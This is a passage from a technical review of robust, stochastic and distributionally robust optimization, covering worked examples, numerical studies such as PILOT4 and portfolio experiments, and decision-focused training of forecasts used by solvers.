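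Σ uⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ (p + qⱼ)zⱼ = p Σ zⱼ + Σ qⱼzⱼ ≤ Γp + Σ qⱼ.

The first step uses the condition on the prices, and the last uses the limits on the errors. So any prices that satisfy the condition give an upper bound on the margin.

Some choice of p and q makes the bound exact. When Γ is a whole number, one such choice is p equal to the Γ-th largest uⱼ and qⱼ = max(uⱼ − p, 0). Then Γp + Σ qⱼ is the sum of the Γ largest uⱼ, which is the margin. Suppose three trips have possible delays of 12, 8 and 5 minutes, and Γ = 2. The worst case is 12 + 8 = 20 minutes. Here p = 8 and q = (4, 0, 0), so the bound is also 2 × 8 + 4 = 20 minutes.

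The margin is therefore the smallest value of Γp + Σ qⱼ. The constraint requires this smallest value to fit within b, which is true exactly when some valid prices fit. The solver can look for those prices along with the plan:

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γp + Σ qⱼ ≤ b,

p + qⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ for every j,

p ≥ 0 and qⱼ ≥ 0.

These constraints are all linear. One constraint with n uncertain coefficients has become n + 1 ordinary constraints, with n + 1 extra variables.

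Bertsimas and Sim also proved a tighter bound based on the binomial distribution. For large n, it is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the Γ that keeps the chance of a violation below 1 percent.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from tighter bound | Share of coefficients protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
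| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

A constraint with only five uncertain coefficients needs full protection because there are too few errors to reliably cancel out. If each coefficient is independently and equally likely to be at its best or its worst, all five are at their worst 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent of the time. The method therefore helps most when a constraint adds up many small independent quantities, while a planner with three suppliers gains almost nothing over the box, which protects against every coefficient being at its worst at once.

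The bounds apply to one constraint at a time. If each of ten constraints has at most a 1 percent chance of being violated, the chance that at least one is violated is at most 10 percent, however the errors in different constraints are related.

### Chance constraints and tail cost

A chance constraint states the goal directly: P(Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε. If the coefficients are independent and normal with standard deviations sⱼ, it is equivalent to

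Σ āⱼxⱼ + k√(Σ sⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

where k is 2.33 for ε = 1 percent. This has the same form as the ellipsoid constraint, with a smaller multiplier. Suppose the depot knows that each trip's error is spread evenly between −6 and 6 minutes. The total error is then close to normal with a standard deviation of 34.6 minutes, and a margin of 81 minutes is enough. The other 101 minutes in the ellipsoid's margin are what the depot pays for not knowing the shape of the distribution. With other distributions, a chance constraint can make the region of feasible plans non-convex, and then solvers have trouble finding the best plan.

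A chance constraint also treats an overrun of a minute and an overrun of a day alike. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the standard measure of tail cost: the average cost over the worst fraction β of outcomes. For a random cost L,

CVaR = smallest value over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/β.

The best t is the cost that L exceeds with probability β. If the scenarios are given as a list and the costs are linear in the plan, the whole expression can be included in a linear program, with t as an extra decision variable.

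In the earlier newsvendor example, where each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1, the order quantity depends on the choice of measure.

| Order | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100.0 (nominal plan) | 79.8 | 371 |
| 125.6 (lowest average cost) | 35.1 | 142 |
| 143.0 (lowest tail cost) | 44.1 | 90 |

The seller who orders 143 pays 9 more on average to cut the tail cost by 52. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a bad day is merely expensive or puts the seller out of business.

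With 100 equally likely scenarios, the 5 percent CVaR is the average cost of the five worst. Now suppose an opponent can change the scenarios' probabilities to raise the average cost, but can't give any scenario more than 20 percent. The opponent would put 20 percent on each of those five. CVaR is therefore the highest average cost over a set of probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace the general result to work on coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR.

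### Protecting against a set of distributions

Stochastic programming needs a probability distribution, which planners rarely know. Robust optimization doesn't need one, but it treats a freak event in U as seriously as an ordinary one. Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise in which the planner specifies an ambiguity set 𝒫 of plausible distributions and solves

minimize over x the largest value of E[cost(x, Z)] over all distributions of Z in 𝒫.

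If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is a stochastic program. If it contains every distribution on U, it is a robust one.

Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. Scarf's result takes two lines to prove. For any order a, the units short are max(D − a, 0) = (|D − a| + D − a)/2, and the average of |D − a| is at most the square root of the average of (D − a)². Therefore

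average units short ≤ ½(√(σ² + (a − μ)²) − (a − μ)).

For the newsvendor above, the highest possible average cost of ordering δ units more than the mean is 5√(400 + δ²) − 4δ. This is lowest at δ = 26.7, so an order of 126.7 guarantees an average cost of at most 60 under any distribution with this mean and standard deviation. If demand is normal, the guarantee adds little to the average cost, which is about 35.2, compared with 35.1 for the best order.

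The distribution that produces a cost of 60 is odd because demand takes only two values, 93.3 on nine days out of ten and 160 on the tenth. Kuhn and colleagues point out that sets defined by moments such as the mean and variance always contain implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Here the odd distribution hardly affects the order, but in other problems such distributions can make the plan needlessly cautious. The guarantee also depends on the moments being right, and it fails if the mean shifts to 140.

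Newer methods start from past data and include every distribution within some distance of it. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a ball of radius r around the data, Kuhn and colleagues prove that

worst average cost ≤ average cost in the data + r × (steepest rate at which cost changes with the uncertain quantity).

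The two sides are equal if the cost is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any value.

For the newsvendor, the steepest rate is 9 for every order, so a radius of 2 adds 18 to the predicted cost of each one and doesn't change which order is best. But the penalty can change the decision when a buyer divides 100 units among suppliers with uncertain prices. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the steepest rate is √(Σ xⱼ²), which is 100 if one supplier gets the whole order and 50 if four suppliers share it equally. The buyer will then spread the order unless one supplier is clearly cheaper. Machine-learning practitioners add the same kind of penalty, called regularization, to keep a model from overfitting its training data. Kuhn and colleagues also cover sets that limit how far the probabilities can change in relative terms. These sets lead to a penalty on the standard deviation of the cost.

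As data accumulate, the planner can shrink the radius, and the problem approaches an ordinary stochastic program. Shrinking the radius makes sense if sampling error is the only concern, but it removes protection against distribution shift, because a ball covers a shift of 40 units in average demand only if its radius is at least 40.

### Decisions that can wait

A static robust plan fixes every decision in advance, which can be far too cautious if some decisions can wait. Suppose a shop faces demand between 80 and 120 units and has room for at most 20 leftovers. It can order now at $1 a unit or top up at $2 a unit once it knows demand. No static robust plan exists, because if the shop fixes both quantities now, the total must be at least 120 to cover high demand and at most 100 to fit the leftovers when demand is low.

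Adjustable robust optimization replaces the later quantity with a rule. *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025) distinguishes a here-and-now decision x from a wait-and-see decision y(z), which depends on the observed data z. The shop can order x = 100 now and another y = (demand − 80)/2 later. This leaves 20 units over if demand is 80 and none if demand is 120. The highest possible cost is $140, and no other rule has a lower maximum, because the shop can't order more than 100 now without risking an overfull storeroom.

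Searching over all possible rules is usually too hard, so planners often restrict themselves to linear ones, y(z) = u + Vz. As long as the coefficients multiplying y are certain, the constraints remain linear in z, and the duality argument for the budget version still applies, with u and V as extra decision variables. The restriction can be wasteful. When demand is exactly 100, a shop following the linear rule buys 10 units it doesn't need, while a shop following the rule "buy only what is missing" buys none. Still, *A survey of adjustable robust optimization* reports that adjustable plans generally achieve better objective values than static ones.

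Stochastic programming has its own version, which minimizes the cost of the first decision plus the expected cost of the recourse. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) defines complete recourse as the case where a feasible later decision exists whatever the planner does first. The shop lacks complete recourse because if it orders 110 units now and demand is 80, no later decision can make room for the 30 leftovers. A model that wrongly assumes complete recourse will underestimate the danger of early decisions. A planner who counts on same-day replacement trucks can make this mistake even if every number in the model is correct.

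### One cause behind many errors

The probability bounds assume that errors are independent, symmetric and within their stated limits. The two exponential bounds also hold if the errors average zero but aren't symmetric. Independence matters most, because the smaller margins rely on errors cancelling.

Suppose that on 5 percent of days a storm makes all 100 of the depot's trips 6 minutes late. No trip exceeds its stated limit, but the total overrun is 600 minutes, and the margin is only 182. The plan then fails on at least 5 percent of days instead of 1 percent. Raising Γ doesn't help until it is close to 100, at which point the budget set is almost the same as the box. Even a 2-minute delay on every trip would exceed the margin, because it adds 200 minutes. The depot's records for any single trip would look normal.

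Partial correlation between errors also makes a large total error more likely. If n errors have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their total is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. If trip errors are spread evenly between −6 and 6 minutes and their total is treated as normal, the chance that the total exceeds 182 minutes is below one in ten million with no correlation, nearly 6 percent with a correlation of 0.1, and about 17 percent with a correlation of 0.3.

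In the correlated version of their model, Bertsimas and Sim apply the budget to causes instead of coefficients. Each coefficient becomes

aⱼ = āⱼ + Σₖ gₖⱼηₖ,

where the ηₖ are independent causes between −1 and 1, and gₖⱼ is the effect of cause k on coefficient j. The worst case now consists of the Γ causes with the largest effect on the total. Suppose that 4 of the 6 minutes come from road conditions that all trips share and 2 from each trip's own circumstances. There are 101 causes, and a 1 percent bound needs Γ = 30.5. The margin is 400 minutes for the roads plus 29.5 × 2 for individual trips, or 459 minutes. That is two and a half times the old margin but still well below the box's 600.

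Counting causes can also change the plan. Suppose a factory needs 70 parts and orders 10 from each of ten suppliers. If any three suppliers fail, it still gets 70. But if eight of the suppliers ship through the same strait, closing the strait removes 80 parts. With a budget of one cause, the correlated model rules out any plan that sends more than 30 of the 100 parts through the strait, so the factory has to find other routes.

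This works only for causes the planner has listed. It also requires nominal values that are right on average. Because a storm never makes a trip faster, the planner has to include the storm's average effect in the nominal trip time. If one forecasting model supplies all 100 trip times and each is 2 minutes too short, the expected total is 3,200 minutes, more than the 3,182 the depot reserved.

The proofs assume that the plan is fixed before the errors occur. That is reasonable for next week's traffic, but estimation errors are already in the nominal values when the solver computes the plan. The optimizer's curse then affects the constraint as well as the objective, and a margin calculated from exp(−Γ²/2n) doesn't account for it.

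### Highly optimized tolerance

Doyle, who found the LQG counterexample, and the physicist Jean Carlson later argued more broadly in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998) that systems optimized for efficiency despite known hazards become extremely sensitive to hazards their designers did not consider. They cite power grids, which withstand most disturbances but occasionally suffer huge cascading failures from small events.

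Carlson and Doyle's main demonstration is a simulated forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one cell, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average density of surviving trees. With randomly placed trees, the yield falls once the forest is dense enough for fire to cross it. Carlson and Doyle instead used a known map of where sparks tend to land and added trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected yield most. The resulting forest had compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were likely and large ones where sparks were rare. Its yield could exceed 0.9.

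The designed forest's efficiency depends on intact firebreaks and on sparks landing where the designer expected. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next block. If sparks land evenly across a forest designed for a concentrated pattern, large fires become more frequent than small ones, because the designer put the largest blocks where few sparks were expected. A forest with randomly placed trees is far less productive at high density, but neither an extra tree nor a different spark pattern affects its typical fires.

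The simulation shows that optimization can create this kind of fragility, but it does not measure how often this happens in real systems. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not represent any specific system realistically. They also concede that a designer can protect against additional hazards, such as flawed firebreaks or several sparks, by giving up some yield. In robust optimization terms, the designer adds those hazards to the uncertainty set.

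Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, estimated how much yield is lost under a related remedy. They left the hazards unchanged but made the designer risk-averse, so that large fires counted more than in proportion to their area. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, while disastrous fires became much rarer. They conjectured that the smaller blocks would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and changed spark patterns, but did not test this. They warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

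Enlarging the set does not fully answer Carlson and Doyle, because the solver uses up any slack beyond the edge of the new set just as it used up the slack around the nominal values. A refinement called the globalized robust counterpart also limits the damage outside the set:

Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b + α × (distance from a to U) for every a, inside U or not.

If the distance is the sum of the deviations in all the coefficients, this is equivalent to the ordinary robust constraint plus the condition that no xⱼ exceeds α in absolute value. In a supply plan, that condition caps how much the buyer orders from any one supplier. The planner can apply the cap without foreseeing why a supplier might fail, but needs to know which suppliers depend on the same strait, since the cap has to apply to their combined orders.

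## Numerical studies on standard planning problems

How badly a nominal plan violates its constraints depends on the problem's coefficients, so researchers have to compute it case by case.

### Ninety linear programs

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) used the commercial solver CPLEX to solve 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library that developers use to test solvers. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent and checked how far each nominal plan broke its constraints.

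NETLIB doesn't record how accurate the coefficients are, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski judged this by appearance. As Ben-Tal and colleagues explain in a 2002 survey, the study treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100, such as 1 or 0.25. It treated every other coefficient as uncertain, because a figure like 8.598819 probably describes a machine or a process, and nobody knows those to seven digits.

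The rule can err in both directions. A conversion factor such as 0.453592 kilograms per pound looks uncertain but is practically exact, while a coefficient of 0.5 may be a rough guess. Leaving out the equalities probably hides some real errors, but including them would have caused false alarms. Ordóñez and Freund (2002) computed condition numbers for the NETLIB problems and found that most were infinite, which means that an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave the problem without an optimal plan. The cause can be as harmless as an equality that appears twice in a model, since any change to one copy makes the two contradict each other. Many of the condition numbers became finite after a solver's standard clean-up simplified the problems.

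In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal plan violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side, the amount that the constraint requires or allows. In six of the 13 the violation was over 100 percent, and in a problem called PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent, as Ben-Tal and colleagues report in *Robust Optimization*. (MOSEK puts the total at 94 problems, but the abstract of the original article gives 90.)

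Violations in the other 77 problems stayed below 50 percent, but the errors were only 0.01 percent. For a fixed plan, the violation of a binding constraint grows in proportion to the errors, so a violation of 5 percent would become 50 percent if the errors were 0.1 percent. With errors as large as those usual in demand forecasts, the number of problems with violations above 50 percent could only be higher.

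The 13 failures out of 90, about 14 percent, are a rate among test problems under assumed errors. NETLIB wasn't designed to represent the plans that companies carry out, and the study didn't track any plan in use. A planner who adds a reserve by hand or corrects the plan on the day may never see a violation that the calculation predicts.

### Constraint 372 of PILOT4

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a sum of 28 terms to be at least 23.387405. In the nominal plan, 20 of the terms are zero because the plan sets their variables to zero, so the sum comes from the other eight.

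| Variable | Coefficient | Quantity in the nominal plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x880 | 1 (treated as exact) | 104,958.32 | +104,958.3 |
| x827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.8 |
| x870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.4 |
| x871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.4 |
| x828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.9 |
| x849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.3 |
| x826 | −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.3 |
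| x829 | −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.8 |
| Sum | | | 23.4 |

The sum is a small difference between two large numbers, about 104,958 and 104,935. If every uncertain coefficient is really 0.1 percent larger in size, the amount subtracted grows by 104.9, and the constraint falls short by the same amount, about 450 percent of the 23.4 it requires.

In the original article, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute this figure to errors of 0.1 percent, but in the 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and colleagues attribute it to errors of 0.01 percent. The table confirms the 0.1 percent value, since errors of 0.01 percent would produce a shortfall of only 10.5, or 45 percent. The count of 13 problems out of 90, however, is for errors of 0.01 percent, so PILOT4's violation of 210,000 percent must come from a different constraint.

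The 450 percent requires every coefficient to err in the harmful direction. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The plan violated the constraint in half of the draws, and by more than 150 percent in 18 percent of them. The average violation was 125 percent. (The coefficients imply that this is the average over the draws that failed; over all draws it would be about half as much.)

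These frequencies describe only the simulation. PILOT4 has one set of true coefficients, which nobody knows, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to assign a probability distribution to the true data in such a case. If one faulty instrument makes all seven uncertain coefficients 0.1 percent too small, the worst case occurs.

Expressing a violation as a percentage of the right-hand side can also make it look larger than it is. The shortfall of 105 units is 4.5 times what the constraint requires, but only 0.1 percent of the 105,000 units on either side of the balance. Raising x880 by 0.1 percent would restore the constraint, provided that nothing else in the plan prevents it and someone notices the shortfall in time. Ben-Tal and colleagues call the nominal plan practically meaningless, which is fair if the constraint is hard and the quantities are final. Roos and Den Hertog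 (2017), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, object that robust optimization treats every constraint as hard throughout the uncertainty set, and that this is often untrue in practice. The NETLIB files don't show which constraints allow some violation.

### What protection cost

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed robust plans for the problems whose nominal plans had failed. According to the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues, protection against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent, and the box and the ellipsoid gave fairly similar results.

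Each of these problems had plans that were almost as good as the optimum and far less sensitive to the data. A nominal model doesn't account for that difference in sensitivity, so the solver returns whichever plan scores highest, even if it leads by a fraction of a percent. This helps explain why the nominal plans were fragile, and the drug company's purchase of RawII had the same cause.

Bertsimas and Sim obtained a less encouraging result for PILOT4 in *The Price of Robustness*. They assumed errors of up to 2 percent in coefficients that looked too precise, and full protection against those errors worsened the objective by 7.11 percent.

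Most of the difference comes from the errors being 20 times larger. If the loss in objective value grew in proportion to the errors, 7.11 percent at 2 percent errors would correspond to about 0.36 percent at 0.1 percent errors, well within the earlier limit. The loss need not grow in proportion, but the two results are compatible. On problems like these, a planner whose data are accurate to three digits can expect protection to worsen the objective only slightly, but one who relies on rough forecasts cannot assume this.

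Bertsimas and Sim had hoped that a smaller budget of uncertainty would recover much of the cost. It recovered very little:

| Bound on the chance that a constraint fails | Loss in the objective |
|---|---|
| 0 (full protection) | 7.11% |
| 2.3% | 6.90% |
| 16% | 6.51% |
| 50% | 3.68% |

Their explanation is that no constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. The effective number appears to be lower still, judging by constraint 372, which has 27 uncertain coefficients and requires a budget of about 13 for a 1 percent bound. Only seven of the 27 multiply a quantity above zero in the nominal plan, so a budget of 13 protects all seven completely. One of them, the coefficient of x827, accounts for half of the total, so the other six are unlikely to offset it. A robust plan would use somewhat different quantities, but optimal plans at a corner typically leave many quantities at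 zero.

### An antenna and a truss

The 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues includes two engineering designs that fail even more severely. One is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring. The combined signal should have a strength between 0.9 and 1 at angles of 77 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The solver minimizes the sidelobe level, which is the strongest signal below 70 degrees.

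No amplifier has exactly the computed setting. The survey gives the sidelobe levels in samples of 100 antennas with independent random errors in the settings:

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

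With errors of 0.1 percent, the nominal antenna sends a signal hundreds of times stronger than the intended beam in directions that should receive almost no signal.

The figures in the table imply that the nominal design is so sensitive because it relies on very large signals cancelling one another. An error of at most 0.1 percent in each setting can change the signal at a given angle by at most 0.1 percent of the sum of the absolute values of the rings' separate contributions. To produce a sidelobe level of 536, that sum must be at least 536,000. When the settings are exact, the contributions cancel to 0.018 or less. The solver used this cancellation to get a slightly better pattern, which is the same weakness as in constraint 372 on a larger scale.

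Ben-Tal and colleagues built both robust designs for errors of 0.1 percent, but the designs also tolerated errors of 2 percent. A planner can't count on this in general. It happens here because protecting against small errors already forces the solver to use modest settings, and a 2 percent error in a modest setting is also small.

The robust design's objective value of 0.065 is 3.6 times the nominal optimum of 0.018, but no physical antenna would have achieved 0.018. When the nominal optimum depends on impossible precision, the percentage increase over it is a poor measure of the performance given up for robustness.

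The other design is a truss, a structure of thin bars that meet at joints. The solver distributes a fixed amount of material among possible bars on a 9-by-9 grid of joints, with one side attached to a wall, to minimize the truss's compliance under a given load. Lower compliance means a stiffer truss. The nominal truss has a compliance of 1.000 under the intended load, but its compliance is 17 times higher under a different load only 1 percent as large.

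Material that doesn't help carry the intended load worsens the nominal objective, so the optimal truss may have almost nothing to resist a push from another direction. The robust version must also withstand occasional loads of up to 10 percent of the main one at any of the 12 joints the nominal design uses. Its compliance under the intended load is 1.002, about a quarter of one percent higher than the nominal truss's. Over the whole set of loads, its compliance is at most 1.003, compared with more than 3,360 for the nominal truss.

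Unlike the antenna, the truss would fail even if every number in the nominal model were correct, because the model omits a small load. Perturbing the listed load by a few percent without changing its direction would not reveal the problem.

Both examples are meant to demonstrate the method, so they are evidence of how severe brittleness can be, but not of how common it is.

### Delivery routes and power schedules

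Routing and scheduling problems contain whole-number decisions, so the argument that an optimal plan sits at a corner with no slack doesn't carry over directly. If a truck holds 100 crates and every customer orders 30, the truck can serve three customers and has space left for 10 crates. The planner gets this slack without giving up any nominal performance.

*A robust optimization approach for the capacitated vehicle routing problem with demand uncertainty* (Sungur, Ordóñez and Dessouky, 2008) compares robust and nominal routes on problems from the research literature. The robust routes protected customers against unmet demand at a small additional cost. The advantage was clearest when customers were clustered and uncertainty was moderate, because the vehicles serving a cluster had enough spare capacity to absorb variations in its demand. When demand varies enough to exhaust that capacity,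 the company needs another vehicle or a long detour, and the cost can jump.

Power system operators normally schedule generators to meet forecast demand and require extra generating capacity as a reserve. *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues, 2013) compared a robust schedule with a conventional schedule plus an adjustable reserve, using data from the New England power system. The robust schedule had economic and operational advantages in simulations. An improvement over a schedule with a reserve is stronger evidence for robust planning than an improvement over a nominal plan with no margin, though the errors in demand were still simulated.

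### Simulated stocks

Investment is another common test of optimization under uncertainty, because an investor can try any rule on past prices. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski created an artificial market of 150 stocks for *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, and Bertsimas and Sim reused it. Expected returns rise steadily from about 15 percent for stock 1 to 20 percent for stock 150, and the possible deviation rises from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. The stocks' returns are independent.

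The nominal plan puts all the money into stock 150. If each return takes either the highest or lowest value in its range with equal probability, the investor gains 49 percent or loses 9 percent.

With a budget of uncertainty between roughly 17 and 41, the robust plan holds all 150 stocks but invests less in those whose returns can deviate more. Its expected return is 16.8 percent, with a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. When Bertsimas and Sim simulated 10,000 outcomes, the return never fell below 12 percent for budgets of 15 or more.

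Raising the budget above about 41 to get more protection abruptly switches the plan to holding only stock 1. So many stocks can now do badly at once that diversification no longer helps, and the solver picks the single stock with the best worst case. That plan guarantees a return of 12.7 percent, but its expected return is only 15 percent.

These results depend mostly on the returns being independent. If every pair of returns had a correlation of 0.3, the diversified plan's standard deviation would be about 8.5 percentage points instead of 1.3. Assuming its return is normally distributed, the plan's chance of losing money would rise from practically zero to about 1 in 40.

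The simulation also gives the planner the true expected returns, which an investor with real data would have to estimate. The nominal plan therefore earns its predicted 20 percent on average, so the optimizer's curse can't arise, and the experiment tests only how each plan handles risk.

### Real stocks and equal weights

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) applied 14 optimization models to seven sets of historical monthly returns. Each model chose a portfolio using a moving window of past data, and they evaluated that portfolio on the following month's returns. They compared the results with dividing the money equally among all the assets, which requires no estimates.

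None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights out of sample on return relative to risk, the value of the return to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required. Several included remedies for estimation error, such as shrinking the estimates or limiting the weights, so the result isn't limited to naive optimization.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the standard method would need to outperform equal weights. With parameters typical of the US stock market, the method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, and the market would certainly change over periods that long.

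This happens because returns are noisy. Suppose a stock's monthly return averages 1 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percent. After ten years, the standard error of the estimated average is still 0.46 percentage points, which can easily exceed the real difference between two stocks. An optimizer that ranks stocks by these estimates therefore mostly selects for luck. Equal weights avoid this error because they don't depend on estimated returns. They are also close to what a distributionally robust planner would choose with a large Wasserstein ball, since the penalty in the earlier supplier example is lowest when all shares are equal.

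Later work disputed how general the finding is. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributed it to the short moving windows, which often produce implausible expected returns. With longer histories, or even simple made-up but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights out-of-sample. *It's All in the Timing* (Kirby and Ostdiek, 2012) argued that the test disadvantaged optimization by targeting very high expected returns, which increases estimation risk and trading. The paper proposed simple rules that adjust the weights as volatility changes, and these outperformed equal weights even after substantial trading costs.

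Both replies weaken the claim that optimization is useless for investors, but they support the diagnosis that bad estimates of expected returns cause its poor results. Both improve the results by relying less on those estimates.

Many quantities in logistics are much easier to estimate. If a truck trip averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 6, then 120 recorded trips give a standard error of about half a minute, less than 2 percent of the average. For the stock, 120 months of data give a standard error of nearly half the average. A company planning deliveries on a familiar road network therefore has less reason than an investor to distrust its averages. A retailer ordering a product with no sales history may have even more reason than the investor to distrust its estimates.

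## Experiments in which AI supplies the model and a solver makes the plan

The portfolio optimizers solved their problems correctly but still did poorly because the estimated returns they used were mostly noise. An AI that supplies forecasts to a solver can cause the same kind of failure if its forecasts are wrong in ways that affect the plan. If the AI also writes the optimization model, it determines which quantities the solver treats as exact.

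### Accurate forecasts that lead to bad plans

Engineers usually train a forecasting model to minimize prediction error, such as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. But a solver uses forecasts only to choose between plans, so an error matters only if it changes which plan the solver chooses.

Suppose a truck can take route A, which will take 60 minutes today, or route B, which will take 70. A forecast of 40 minutes for A and 80 for B is off by 20 and 10 minutes, but the solver still picks A. A forecast of 66 minutes for A and 65 for B is off by only 6 and 5, but the solver picks B and the trip takes 10 minutes longer.

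Decision-focused training replaces the prediction error with the cost of the decision that the forecast leads to. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast, and x*(c) the plan that is optimal for c. The loss that Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed is

cᵀx*(ĉ) − cᵀx*(c),

which is 0 for the first forecast above and 10 for the second.

Training algorithms improve a model in small steps, and this loss gives them little to go on. It stays flat until the solver switches plans, and then it jumps. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, describe the remedy, which is to train on a convex substitute:

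(largest value over x of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀx) + 2ĉᵀx*(c) − cᵀx*(c).

The substitute is never smaller than the true loss. Setting x = x*(ĉ) in the first term makes the whole expression equal to the true loss plus 2(ĉᵀx*(c) − ĉᵀx*(ĉ)), and the added part can't be negative because x*(ĉ) minimizes ĉᵀx. In the example, the substitute is zero if B's forecast time is at least 5 minutes longer than A's, and it rises by 2 for every minute the gap is below 5. For the forecast of 66 and 65, it is 12.

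Decision-focused training can also change what a forecast means. In the newsvendor example, average demand is 100, but a forecasting model trained on the costs of shortages and leftovers would learn to output about 125.6, the best order. That overestimates average demand, so a manager who used it to plan staffing would hire too many people.

### Separate and integrated estimation

Training a model on the decision is not always better than training it to fit the data. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared two ways of choosing from a family of probability distributions, such as all normal distributions with a given spread. Separate estimation picks the distribution that best explains the data (the maximum likelihood estimate), then optimizes the plan for it. Integrated estimation picks the distribution whose optimal plan would have cost the least on the past data. They compared the methods by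 regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan.

If the family contains the true distribution, the regret of both methods shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but separate estimation does better in large samples, where it is no more likely than integrated estimation to exceed any given level of regret. This is because regret near the optimum is roughly quadratic in the estimation error, and maximum likelihood has the smallest error that standard estimators can achieve in large samples.

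If the assumed family doesn't contain the true distribution, the order of the methods reverses. Separate estimation converges to a plan whose regret is at least as high as that of integrated estimation, and more data doesn't help. Sample average approximation, which doesn't assume a family, moves from last to first.

The newsvendor problem shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the seller assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20 and estimates only the mean. With separate estimation, the seller orders 25.6 units more than average past demand. With integrated estimation, the seller orders the quantity that would have cost the least over the past weeks. The table gives approximate average regret, calculated with the standard large-sample formulas.

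| Real standard deviation | Separate, 52 weeks of data | Integrated, 52 weeks of data | Separate, unlimited data | Integrated, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (assumption correct) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 40 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 0 |

Separate estimation uses all 52 weeks to estimate the mean. The integrated method is noisier because it depends mostly on the few weeks with the highest demand, but it doesn't rely on the assumed spread. When the real standard deviation is 22, it needs roughly 125 weeks of data to perform as well as separate estimation. The table also suggests that trusting a badly wrong assumption is a worse mistake than using integrated estimation unnecessarily, since the first adds almost 20 to the cost and the second adds less than 1 to a minimum cost of about 35.

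In the 2023 theory, the preferred method changed as soon as the family was even slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) removed this jump in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* by splitting regret into a constant, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Integrated estimation is never worse on the first two parts. Separate estimation can do better on the last part when the family is nearly right, and that part matters most when data are scarce. In that situation, separate estimation also makes very large regrets less likely.

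So decision-focused training can overfit by fitting the plan to noise in the past costs. The same article proves a bound on how far the true cost can exceed the average cost on the training data. The bound's main term grows with √(q/n), where q is the number of parameters. Elmachtoub and colleagues consider such bounds too loose to show which method is better.

These results don't settle the question for large neural networks. In the basic version of the 2023 theorem, the family can't have more parameters than the plan has decisions, but a network may have millions. Both articles also assume that observations come independently from one unchanging process, so they don't cover distribution shift, which makes a model that has learned to output 125.6 just as outdated as one that has learned to output 100.

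### Benchmarks that reward the nominal answer

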